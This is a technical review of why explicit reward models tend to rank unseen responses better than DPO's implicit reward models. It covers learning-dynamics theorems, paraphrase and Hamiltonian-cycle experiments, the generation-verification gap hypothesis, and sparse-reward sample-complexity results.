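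The theorem guarantees the explicit model above-chance accuracy only if $\mathbf{u}^*$ already has it. If the hidden representations reflect wording more strongly than meaning, the explicit model could do worse than the implicit model, whose accuracy is at chance.

The implicit result also depends less on the optimizer than the explicit result does. Adam doesn't change a parameter whose gradient has always been zero, so the implicit result also holds for Adam without weight decay. The explicit result would change, since Adam tends towards a different max-margin direction.

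### New prompts with familiar answers

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) proves, under almost the same assumptions, that an implicit reward model can generalize well. Im and Li also train only the unembedding matrix on one-token responses, but they test on new prompts with responses seen in training.

The prompts ask whether a statement is something the model would say, and the right answer depends on a value such as risk aversion. Each of $K$ values has two clusters of prompts, one with statements that express the value and one with statements that go against it. All prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected responses. Their hidden representations lie close to a common center. Apart from a component that all prompts share, the representations of different values point in perpendicular directions.

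The margin on a new prompt then changes according to the feature product given above. Training prompts from the same cluster have a token factor of 2 and similar hidden representations, so they widen the margin in the right direction. Im and Li bound the share of wrong rankings after a fixed, finite amount of training by

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45},$$

where $Q$ is the number of training examples in each cluster. The number of examples needed per cluster thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. For ten values, the bound falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster.

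That figure is of limited use because the bound holds only with high probability, and for ten values the theorem's lower limit on this probability stays below zero until each cluster has at least 160,000 examples. The theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much data a developer needs. Im and Li also fine-tuned every parameter of Llama 2 with DPO on between 1 and 16 personas, each a collection of statements expressing one trait or view. The margin on new statements grew during training, and grew more slowly with more personas, as their analysis predicts.

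The two theorems are compatible because a one-token implicit reward model can transfer what it learns to a new prompt through $\mathbf{h}_x$, but not to a new answer. Real preference data fall between repeated and new answers, since long responses rarely repeat word for word but share many tokens.

### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer in a small experiment. From the same collection of personas, they took statements about agreeableness and used 80 as training prompts and 40 as test prompts. The chosen response always agrees with the statement, and the rejected one disagrees. For each prompt they picked the responses at random from a few fixed wordings:

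| | Agrees (chosen) | Disagrees (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "A truthful reply is ..." or "In my view, the answer is ...", with "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say ..." or "My judgement: ...", with "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be ...", with "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward ...", with "not really" or "nope" |

They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds and 50 passes through the data. Training changed every parameter, including the backbone. The average accuracies were:

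| Wording | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Original | Test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The implicit models handled new prompts perfectly when the wording stayed the same, which fits Im and Li's result. With new wording, the models failed even on the training prompts. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

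The explicit models' success was predictable before reward training. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin head from the language models' initial hidden representations. It ranked all of the paraphrases correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models. This strongly supports the theory's predictions about explicit models, at least for a distinction as simple as agreeing and disagreeing.

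The result for the implicit reward models is harder to interpret, because the theorem predicts an accuracy of 0.5 on unseen tokens but the models scored about 0.02. They had learned to rank the wrong paraphrase higher almost every time.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to the negative coefficients. Their effects cancel for one-token answers, because both answers follow the same context, but only partly cancel from the second token onwards, where the contexts differ. Suppose a paraphrase of the chosen answer has a context whose inner product is 1 with the chosen answer's context and 0.5 with the rejected answer's. If both coefficients are −0.44, the change in the paraphrase's reward is proportional to $-0.44 \cdot 1 + 0.44 \cdot 0.5 = -0.22$, so training would lower its reward. For a paraphrase of the rejected answer with the two inner products swapped, the change is proportional to $+0.22$,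 so training would raise its reward.

This shows that the equation allows such a reversal, but it doesn't prove that negative coefficients caused the one in the experiment. The wording of the answers suggests a simpler cause. About half of the rejected training answers begin with "My", and so does every paraphrase that agrees. The paraphrases that disagree begin with "I", which no training answer does. Whenever training lowers the probability of opening with "My", it also lowers the reward of the agreeing paraphrase relative to the disagreeing one. In the formula for a single token, each pair whose rejected answer opens with "My" changes that margin by −1 times the common factor, and the other pairs don't change it.

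Even if this was the main cause, the experiment shows that implicit models depend on tokens much more than explicit ones do, because the explicit models trained on the same answers, with the same misleading "My", and ranked every paraphrase correctly. But the accuracy of 0.02 would then be partly an accident of the wording, and paraphrases with other openings might score closer to 0.5. Swapping the openings of the two paraphrases would be an easy check. There are only two paraphrases on each side, so the 120 prompts amount to many repetitions of four comparisons.

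### Longer responses

The theorem covers only one-token responses, and its argument fails for longer ones. In the one-token case, an unseen token's row of $\mathbf{U}$ stays fixed because the softmax denominators of the chosen and rejected answers cancel. In longer responses, they still cancel at the first token but not at later ones, because the model predicts the next token differently after "A truthful" than after "My judgement". The loss then has a nonzero gradient for nearly every row of $\mathbf{U}$, including the rows of tokens that never occur in training, so accuracy on unseen wording can end up above or below 0.5.

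Im and Li also derived the dynamics for longer responses, which contain the same kinds of terms as $\rho$: one for matching tokens, one for the probability of each token in the other's context, and one for how similar the predictions are. They do not prove a guarantee for this case and describe doing so as highly nontrivial.

In a long response, most pairs of positions hold different tokens. A ten-token paraphrase of a ten-token answer produces 100 products in the sum for the chosen response alone, and perhaps two or three of them involve a matching token. Many of the matches will be words such as "the", which occur in both good and bad answers. The sum of the remaining products can help or harm, depending on the probabilities and hidden representations, so the equation alone doesn't predict accuracy on a given dataset.

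A second difference is that the implicit equation uses the hidden representations at every position, while an explicit reward model normally uses only the last. Representations from the middle of a response could be misleading, because they don't reflect its full meaning. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on the average of the representations at all positions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and general chat data. These models performed much like ordinary explicit ones and were still more robust to rewording than the implicit models. This suggests that the token coefficients are the more important difference, although a mid-response representation could still mislead when the last word reverses the meaning.

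### Generative reward models

A generative reward model also uses the unembedding matrix, but in effect as a linear head on the hidden representation from which it predicts its verdict. Razin and colleagues derived the learning dynamics of generative reward models for the loss that Zhang and colleagues use.

Their formula becomes simpler if the model gives all its probability to "Yes" and "No". Write $\bar{p}$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probability of "Yes" after the new, the chosen and the rejected response, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ for the hidden representations at the verdict. Then

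$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = 2\eta\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,\big[(1-p^+)\langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}^+\rangle - p^- \langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}^-\rangle\big].$$

Similarity to the chosen response always raises the reward, and similarity to the rejected one always lowers it. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, the expression equals $\tfrac{1}{4}\eta\,\langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}^+ - \mathbf{h}^-\rangle$. This is the explicit update with a different constant and with the representations taken at the verdict.

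The match is less exact in other cases. The loss has a separate term for each response, so the two inner products can have different weights. A model that starts by answering "Yes" to nearly everything learns mainly from the rejected responses, and features common to both responses no longer cancel. If the model gives some probability to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", the coefficient for the rejected response can become positive. The coefficients still depend on the verdict probabilities, not on whether two responses share a word.

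In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, both the generative and the explicit models ranked the paraphrases perfectly. Using the unembedding matrix therefore doesn't by itself make a reward model fail on new wording. The failure arises when the model uses the matrix rows for the words in the response.

### Training the backbone as well

Developers usually train the backbone too, which adds a term to each equation for the change in the hidden representations. This term depends on the network's architecture and has no simple general form. Razin and colleagues argue that it doesn't cancel the effects they identified, since their experiments trained every parameter and still matched the predictions. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because they never froze the backbone in these experiments and so did not measure how much the extra term contributed to the results.

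For an explicit model whose head starts at zero, the extra term is zero at the first step, because changing the hidden representation has no effect on a reward that is zero everywhere. An implicit model starts with a pretrained unembedding matrix, so the extra term matters from the beginning, and it can help with unseen tokens. To see how, return to the one-word answers and let gradient descent adjust $\mathbf{h}_x$ directly, as a stand-in for training the backbone. A step on "yes" over "no" moves $\mathbf{h}_x$ in the direction $\mathbf{U}_{\text{yes}} - \mathbf{U}_{\text{no}}$. The margin between the unseen answers then changes by

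$$\eta g \beta^2\, \big\langle \mathbf{U}_{\text{certainly}} - \mathbf{U}_{\text{nope}},\; \mathbf{U}_{\text{yes}} - \mathbf{U}_{\text{no}}\big\rangle.$$

If pretraining has made the row for "certainly" similar to the row for "yes", and the row for "nope" similar to the row for "no", this is positive, and the implicit model learns to rank the unseen pair correctly. The theorem's accuracy of exactly 0.5 therefore depends on freezing the backbone. With a trainable backbone, an implicit model can generalize through token similarities learned in pretraining.

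This effect was evidently too weak to keep the implicit models from failing in the experiment with paraphrased answers. It might be stronger in other settings, and it could differ between language models. Running that experiment with the backbone frozen and then unfrozen, and with openings that don't occur in the training answers, would show how much each term contributes.

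## Is the gap caused by generating being harder than judging?

If the gap is in ranking accuracy, it probably isn't caused by generating being harder than judging. An implicit reward model can learn to tell correct responses from incorrect ones without learning to write correct ones. The difficulty of writing good responses may still help explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO.

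It is natural to suspect that generating being harder than judging causes the gap, because an implicit reward model is also a language model. Training it to prefer a response raises the probability of that response relative to the rejected one, so it seems to have to learn both to generate and to judge, while an explicit reward model only has to judge. Swamy and colleagues developed the most careful version of this idea to explain why policies trained in two stages tend to beat policies trained with DPO.

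### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. You can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, which is roughly the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

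Researchers call this a generation-verification gap, although *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that work on language models uses the term for several distinct phenomena. A model usually gives a verdict by choosing between a few tokens, while it writes a response by making a long series of choices from its whole vocabulary.

For some tasks, generating is no harder than judging. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, generating gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. If half of all possible answers were correct, a random guess would succeed half the time, however hard the answers were to check. Many different summaries of a post are acceptable, so it isn't obvious that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Swamy and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries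 about as good as those picked by reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Judging summaries evidently doesn't take a large model, but the test doesn't measure how large a model is needed to write them.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a precise sense in which rewards can be simpler than policies. If a reward function only marks answers as correct or incorrect, many policies are optimal for it, because a policy may favor any of the correct answers. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, optimal policies choose uniformly from some subset of the correct answers to each question. They prove that maximum likelihood can fail if the learner knows only that the reward comes from a small set, while a different learner succeeds with a number of examples that grows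 logarithmically with the size of that set.

This supports the premise, but for a learner trained on demonstrations of correct answers instead of preference pairs. In RLHF and DPO, the KL penalty also leaves exactly one optimal policy for each reward function, so the counting argument doesn't apply there.

### A claim about implicit bias

When explicit and implicit reward models can express the same functions, there are as many candidate policies as candidate rewards, so the number of candidates can't be why one is easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second premise, that training finds simple functions from fewer examples even when the network could express complicated ones. They list several possible reasons, including gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with a small norm, but don't commit to any of them.

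Given both premises, two-stage RLHF has a clear advantage. The first stage finds a simple reward function that fits the preferences, and the second finds the best policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that this restriction would be enough to explain the difference. If DPO searched only the restricted set, it would find the same policy as RLHF, provided the reinforcement learning stage is exact and the policy DPO finds corresponds to a simple reward. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training in two stages.

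The hypothesis is therefore a claim about how parameterization shapes implicit bias. It requires training to favor simple rewards more strongly when a linear head computes the reward than when log-probabilities do. If training favored them equally in both cases, DPO would in effect search the restricted set too, and the gap would disappear. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap to parameterization, arguing that implicit reward models depend on particular tokens, but the two accounts disagree about what the implicit formula makes hard to learn.

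### Online and offline training from the same pairs

To test their hypothesis, Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using the same 93,000 human preferences between summaries. For offline DPO, they trained directly on the preference pairs. For online DPO, they first trained an explicit reward model on those pairs, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy and ranked them with the reward model. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became the chosen and rejected responses. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and used the same optimizer and hyperparameters.

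GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. Online DPO beat offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO also beat a second pass of offline DPO. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, the online policy's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points higher. An online round also improved a measure that combines the fit to the human preferences with the KL penalty and doesn't involve GPT-4o.

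This is puzzling because online DPO had no additional human preferences to learn from. The reward model learned from the same pairs, and passing data through a model can lose information about the preferences but can't add any.

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | The labels came from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they contained no new preferences |
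| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model | Both methods used the same penalty; in earlier studies, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Both used the same optimizer, and nearly tripling the online training data barely helped |
| Explicit reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still helped when a single policy had written all the training pairs |
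| Explicit reward models generalize better to new kinds of responses | They were already better on unseen pairs from the training distribution, so this needs an explanation of its own |

The first explanation is stronger when the samples come with new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a form of DPO that collects new preferences on its own responses in every round. The number of comparisons it needs depends on coverage, a quantity that is larger when the starting policy's responses represent the target policy's poorly. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target parameters, online DPO needs about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times the coverage. In the worst case, a learner that sees only the starting policy's responses needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the coverage. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two factors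 are 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

In this model, the same parameters describe the reward and the policy, so online training can outperform offline training even when generating is no harder than judging. But in the proof, the online learner receives new, exact preferences. Swamy and colleagues' policies never received such preferences, so the proof can't explain their result.

The last row of the table is more a reason to look for a deeper cause than a refutation. If the explicit reward model ranks summaries better than the DPO model does, for whatever reason, training a policy on its rankings could produce a better policy. Reliance on particular tokens is one possible reason, and Razin and colleagues suggest that it may contribute to DPO's weaker policies.

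### Narrowing the gap on purpose

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where generating is about as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In the first experiment, the policy wrote summaries of at most two words. If a response were a single token, the optimal policy could be computed from the rewards with a softmax, so learning it would be no harder than learning the rewards. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. A round of online DPO improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

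The second task made judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the same order. A reward model needs the reference summary of every post to compute this score, and having those summaries would make the best response trivial to write. Online DPO gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the best possible score.

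Both results agree with the prediction, but other causes could produce them. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely outputs. Many of the 25 two-word summaries of each post were probably identical, and the best and worst may have differed too little for the policy to learn much from them. In the ROUGE-L task, the prompt doesn't include the reference summary, so no reward model could score responses to new posts accurately. Training on a poor reward model's rankings would be useless under any explanation.

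The two-word result is still some evidence against the token-level account as an explanation of policy quality. Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens applies to one-token responses, so one might expect the explicit reward model to keep its advantage when summaries are very short. But the online advantage nearly disappeared, which fits Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis better unless repeated samples caused this.

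The constant gap of 10 to 12 points is weaker evidence, because the hypothesis predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data but not how much data that would take.

### An implicit reward model can judge without generating

Razin and colleagues dispute the claim that implicit reward models rank responses worse because they must also be able to generate them. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response to a prompt at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if its probability of generating a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's.

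The proof constructs such a model. Let $p$ be the reference model's total probability of giving a correct response to some prompt. Multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and leave the incorrect ones as they are. To make the probabilities add up to one again, divide them all by

$$Z = p\,e^{\delta/\beta} + 1 - p.$$

The implicit reward is then $\delta - \beta \ln Z$ for every correct response and $-\beta \ln Z$ for every incorrect one, a difference of $\delta$. Since $Z$ is at least 1, the probability of a correct response has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

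With a margin of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.01$, this factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. If the reference model gives a correct response once in a million attempts, the new model does so at most about once in 7,000, even though it ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of success falls no faster than an inverse power of the prompt's length. A constant factor can't make an inefficient generator efficient, so they conclude that a perfect verifier can remain an inefficient generator.

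Learning theory has a loosely related distinction between computing the probability of a given output and sampling from the distribution. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) notes that the two are not computationally equivalent in general. Both are easy for a language model, because it samples from the same next-token probabilities that it uses for scoring. The verifier that Razin and colleagues construct can easily produce responses, but almost all of them are wrong.

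### What happens at larger margins

The bound is uninformative when $\delta/\beta$ is large, as it often is in practice. In the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues, $\beta$ was 0.01 and the average training loss fell below 0.04. A pair with a loss of 0.04 has a reward difference of about 3.2, which makes $\delta/\beta$ about 320 and the factor about $10^{139}$. No probability can grow that much unless it starts below about $10^{-139}$.

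At large margins, a verifier in this strict sense even has to be a good generator. Its definition requires the probability of every correct response to grow by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as much as that of any incorrect one. Adding up over all responses gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{correct})}{1 - \pi(\text{correct})} \;\geq\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of only 0.2, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 490 million. A model that started with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct response would succeed 99.8% of the time.

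This conclusion may not hold for real reward models, because nobody trains or tests them on every incorrect response. Suppose each test pair consists of a correct proof and a plausible but flawed one. A model could lower the probability of all such flawed proofs and move that probability to gibberish, which never appears in a pair. It would then rank every test pair correctly, by an arbitrarily wide margin, without making correct proofs any more likely. This is a stronger reason than the theorem to think that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to generate correct ones.

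### The Hamiltonian cycle experiment

These arguments show what an implicit reward model can do, but gradient descent might not find such a solution. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Computer scientists believe that finding such a cycle is much harder than checking one. Each prompt listed the edges of a 10-vertex graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that doesn't.

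Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs, with three random seeds. Both types ranked all the training pairs correctly. On 200 new pairs, accuracy was 0.993 for the implicit models and 0.980 for the explicit ones, a difference of two or three pairs. They then had the implicit models generate one response to each of the 1,200 prompts, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Other graph sizes, edge densities, learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

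The lack of correct responses is not surprising. If a graph has only one Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of the 3,628,800 possible vertex orders trace it, since the cycle can start at any of the 10 vertices and run in either direction. A random order is therefore correct about once in 181,000 attempts, and a model 148 times better than that would still be correct only about once in 1,200.

The experiment is well suited to separating the two accounts because both responses in a pair contain the same ten numbers, so no single token reveals the answer. Without that cue, the implicit models showed no disadvantage in ranking, although they were still far from able to generate correct responses. This counterexample refutes the claim that implicit reward models must rank worse wherever generating is harder than judging.

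It is less clear how far the result extends to other tasks. On average, these graphs have 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random order of the vertices uses about six edges that don't exist. A reward model can reject the order after detecting any one of them. The task also suits the implicit formula, which adds up one term per token, because each step of a cycle is valid or invalid on its own. The quality of a chat response often depends on how its parts fit together. The test would be harder if the rejected order used only one edge that doesn't exist, or if the task were one in which no single step reveals the mistake.

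### Ranking accuracy and policy quality

Most of the disagreement between the two papers disappears once one separates ranking from generating. The main experiments by Swamy and colleagues compare policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF. Their own experiment shows that a model can rank cycles almost perfectly and still be useless for finding them. Online training wouldn't necessarily help in such an extreme case, because with 25 samples per graph, the policy would almost never write a cycle for the reward model to pick.

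The papers do conflict over why explicit reward models rank responses better than token-by-token ones when predicting unseen human preferences. Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain this result, but the need to generate good responses can't be the general reason for it. They further argue that a token-by-token reward has to represent a more complicated function even if nobody samples from the model. The theorem by Razin and colleagues doesn't settle whether that argument is right.

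Swamy and colleagues have some evidence about policies that doesn't depend on comparing two types of reward model. When they drew several summaries from a DPO policy and used a DPO reward model to choose among them, the chosen summaries were better than the policy's usual ones. This suggests that DPO training can produce a model that is better at judging summaries than at writing them. However, choosing the response with the highest implicit reward has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, so part of the improvement may only show that the penalty had limited the policy.

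## Does an implicit reward model have to fit a more complicated target?

In one sense, an implicit reward model does have to fit a more complicated target than an explicit one, which needs only the reward. To give every response the right reward, an implicit model needs the right probability for each token, and those probabilities depend on both the reward and what the reference model would write next. However, a model can rank responses correctly without getting these probabilities right, and the main theorem about the extra difficulty assumes a learner very unlike an ordinarily trained reward model.

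Swamy and colleagues also discussed the idea that a token-by-token reward is harder to represent. Shi and colleagues made this idea precise and built a task in which the implicit model needs more data.

### How the reference model enters the target

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each complete response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. A language model produces one token at a time, so it needs the corresponding next-token probabilities. To find them, add up the optimal policy's probabilities over all responses that begin with the same tokens. Write $y_{\leq t}$ for the first $t$ tokens and define

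$$q^*(y_{\leq t}) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\leq t}\big],$$

where the average runs over the reference model's ways of finishing the response. The optimal next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\; e^{q^*(y_{\leq t})/\beta}.$$

The function $q^*$ is a value function, a measure of how much reward to expect from here on. If $\beta$ is large, it is close to the ordinary average of the future rewards, and if $\beta$ is small, it is close to the highest reward still within reach. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is simply the reward. Otherwise it follows from the values one token later:

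$$q^*(y_{\leq t}) = \beta \ln \sum_{s} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x,y_{\leq t})\, e^{q^*(y_{\leq t},\,s)/\beta}.$$

This recursion mixes the reward with the reference model's future behavior at every step.

The mixture disappears when you add up the tokens. The optimal policy's implicit reward for one token is $q^*(y_{\leq t}) - q^*(y_{<t})$, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum over a whole response. This leaves $r(x,y) - \beta \ln Z(x)$, which is the right reward up to the usual offset. But the model has to produce this sum from separate terms, and only one set of terms is correct because the next-token probabilities must add up to one.

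### A two-word example

Suppose the answers to the basil question have two words. The first is "Definitely", "Water" or "Maybe", and the second is "less" or "more". The reward is 1 for "less" and 0 for "more", whatever the first word is. The reference model chooses each opening a third of the time, but it continues them differently. With $\beta = 1$, the target for the implicit model is:

| Opening | Reference probability of "less" next | Value $q^*$ of the opening | Implicit reward of the opening | Implicit reward of "less" | Sum |
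|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Maybe | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

An explicit reward model needs only one weight here, on whether the second word is "less". The implicit model also needs a separate adjustment for each opening, because "Maybe" usually leads to good advice and "Definitely" usually leads to bad advice. In this sense, a sparse reward, which depends on few features, becomes a dense target, which depends on many. With a different reference model, the adjustments would change even if the reward stayed the same.

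A model can get the adjustments wrong and still rank the answers correctly. Suppose it learns the right probabilities for the second word but leaves the openings unchanged. Its rewards are 0.84, 0.38 and 0.07 for the three "less" answers, and −0.16, −0.62 and −0.93 for the "more" answers. Every "less" answer still ranks above every "more" answer, although the smallest difference between the two groups has fallen from 1 to 0.22.

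### A theorem about sparse rewards

Shi and colleagues turned this effect into a theorem about two-token responses. They describe the first token $a$ by a vector $\psi(a)$ of $d$ features, and the pair $(a,b)$ by another such vector. The true reward is

$$r(a,b) = \beta\,\big(\langle w, \psi(a)\rangle + \psi_1(a,b)\big),$$

where only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $w$ are nonzero and $\psi_1$ is the first feature of the pair. They choose this feature to be $\psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + \langle v, \psi(a)\rangle$, where $v$ can have nonzero entries everywhere.

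The explicit model gives each position its own linear weights, so its first-token weights only have to equal the sparse vector $w$, while the implicit model's have to equal $w + v$. The implicit model's second-token softmax compares different $b$ after the same $a$, so $\langle v, \psi(a)\rangle$ is the same for every $b$ and cancels. The first-token weights therefore have to include $v$.

The error in the theorem is the average squared difference between the true and learned reward differences on the $n$ training pairs. An explicit model that may use at most $k$ features achieves an error of order

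$$\frac{k \log d}{n},$$

while no estimator for the implicit model can do better than order $d/n$ in the worst case, once $n$ is large enough.

The size of this advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model on frozen features used 4.2% to 7.5% of those features. With 2,000 features, $d$ would then be about 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as $k \log d$, so the implicit model would need about two to three times as much data, ignoring constants.

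### What the theorem needs

The assumptions make the task easier to analyze but less like real training. Both learners are given the correct second-token weights. Every response in the dataset repeats its first token, and the pairs cover all $d$ feature directions about equally. The lower limit for the implicit model applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2 \log d$, or about 30 million pairs for 2,000 features. The proof does not extend to three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same effect.

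The choice of estimator matters even more. To reach the $k \log d / n$ rate, the explicit learner must find the best set of at most $k$ features, and with 100 relevant features out of 2,000 there are more than $10^{170}$ sets to compare. A practical alternative is to penalize the sum of the absolute weights, but for this they prove only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Where the implicit model's lower bound applies, this guarantee is weaker than the one they prove for ordinary DPO.

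If both learners simply minimized the Bradley-Terry loss, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, they would learn exactly the same rewards in this task. The two losses are identical except that the implicit model's first-token weights include $v$. The explicit learner does better because it searches for sparse weights, which helps only because its target is sparse. A DPO learner could in principle do the same by computing $v$ from the reference model and the features, then searching for a sparse correction to it, but the lower limit treats $v$ as unknown.

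The theorem is therefore about how well particular estimators can do, not about the implicit bias of gradient descent. Gradient descent on an ordinary linear head favors weights with a small Euclidean norm, which does not make them sparse. The theorem would explain how real reward models behave if training a whole network favored rewards that depend on few features, but it does not show this.

Shi and colleagues also prove a version for policies. The value of RLHF's policy falls short of the ideal by at most order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$, while DPO's worst-case shortfall is at least of order $d^2/n$. The DPO bound shrinks faster as data grows, so it is larger than the RLHF bound only up to a certain number of pairs. With 2,000 features, 100 of them relevant, that number is about 10 million, again ignoring constants, which is too few pairs for the DPO bound to apply. The theorem would show a clear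 advantage for RLHF only with much sparser rewards.

The setup also leaves out the mechanism behind reliance on particular tokens. The policy in the theorem scores each next token by applying the same weights to features of the text including that token, whereas a real language model gives each token its own row of the unembedding matrix. The theorem and the learning dynamics of Razin and colleagues therefore isolate two different consequences of the implicit formula.

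### When one of the models is too weak

A more complicated target can also be a problem with unlimited data, if the model can't represent it. Shi and colleagues compared the values of the resulting policies in this case:

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy model express the ideal policy? | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
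| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case; equal if both can express the same rewards |

One of their examples has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The policy's scores are limited to $x/2$ for A, $-x/2$ for B and 0 for C, where $x$ lies between −4 and 4, so it cannot lower C's probability without favoring A or B over the other.

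Given the true reward, RLHF moves $x$ to one end of this range. This makes either A or B less likely, but it also lowers the probability of C to about 12%. DPO instead fits the preferences. The preference for A over C pushes $x$ up and the preference for B over C pushes it down by the same amount, so $x$ stays at zero and the policy still produces C a third of the time. Collecting new preferences on the policy's own responses doesn't help in this example, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO closer to RLHF.

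The same restriction can instead apply to the reward model, with the policy free to take any form. The explicit reward model then learns the same reward for all three responses, for the same reason, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged. DPO finds the ideal policy, which produces C about three times in a million.

Gopalan and colleagues also find that DPO can reverse preferences or lower the policy's average reward when the policy class can't express the true reward. Shi and colleagues think policies are more likely than reward models to be too weak, since $q^*$ is harder to represent than the reward. They note that developers sometimes get acceptable results from a reward model much smaller than the policy.

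They also suggest that the difference between the two policies always reflects the quality of the rewards behind them, but this depends on what quality means. In one of their own constructions, the explicit reward model fits the preferences better than the implicit one, but RLHF still produces the worse policy because the policy model is restricted.

These results are about policies and infinite data, so they do not directly explain why implicit models rank new responses worse. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, both types of model could fit their training data.

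### Experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answer pairs in which one label marks the better answer and another marks the safer one. For the experiments on weak models, they treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward.

To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its head and last layer. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. With the weak policy, however, RLHF used the true reward, so that comparison assumes perfect reward learning. When neither model is restricted, the two methods share an optimum but take different paths towards it, and RLHF still outperformed online DPO when they scaled up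 the rewards.

The experiment on sample size is closer to the question of ranking. It compared explicit and implicit reward models trained from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once with the "better" labels and once with the "safer" labels. All the models ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. As the amount of training data fell, the explicit models outperformed the implicit ones on both kinds of label.

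This result agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for the theorem's explanation. The explicit models had an ordinary linear head and no sparsity constraint, so the theorem does not predict an advantage for them. An implicit model that relies on particular tokens would also do worse with less data, because it would have seen fewer of the words in the test responses. Training accuracy was as low as 85%, so part of the difference could come from how well each type of model fitted its training data.

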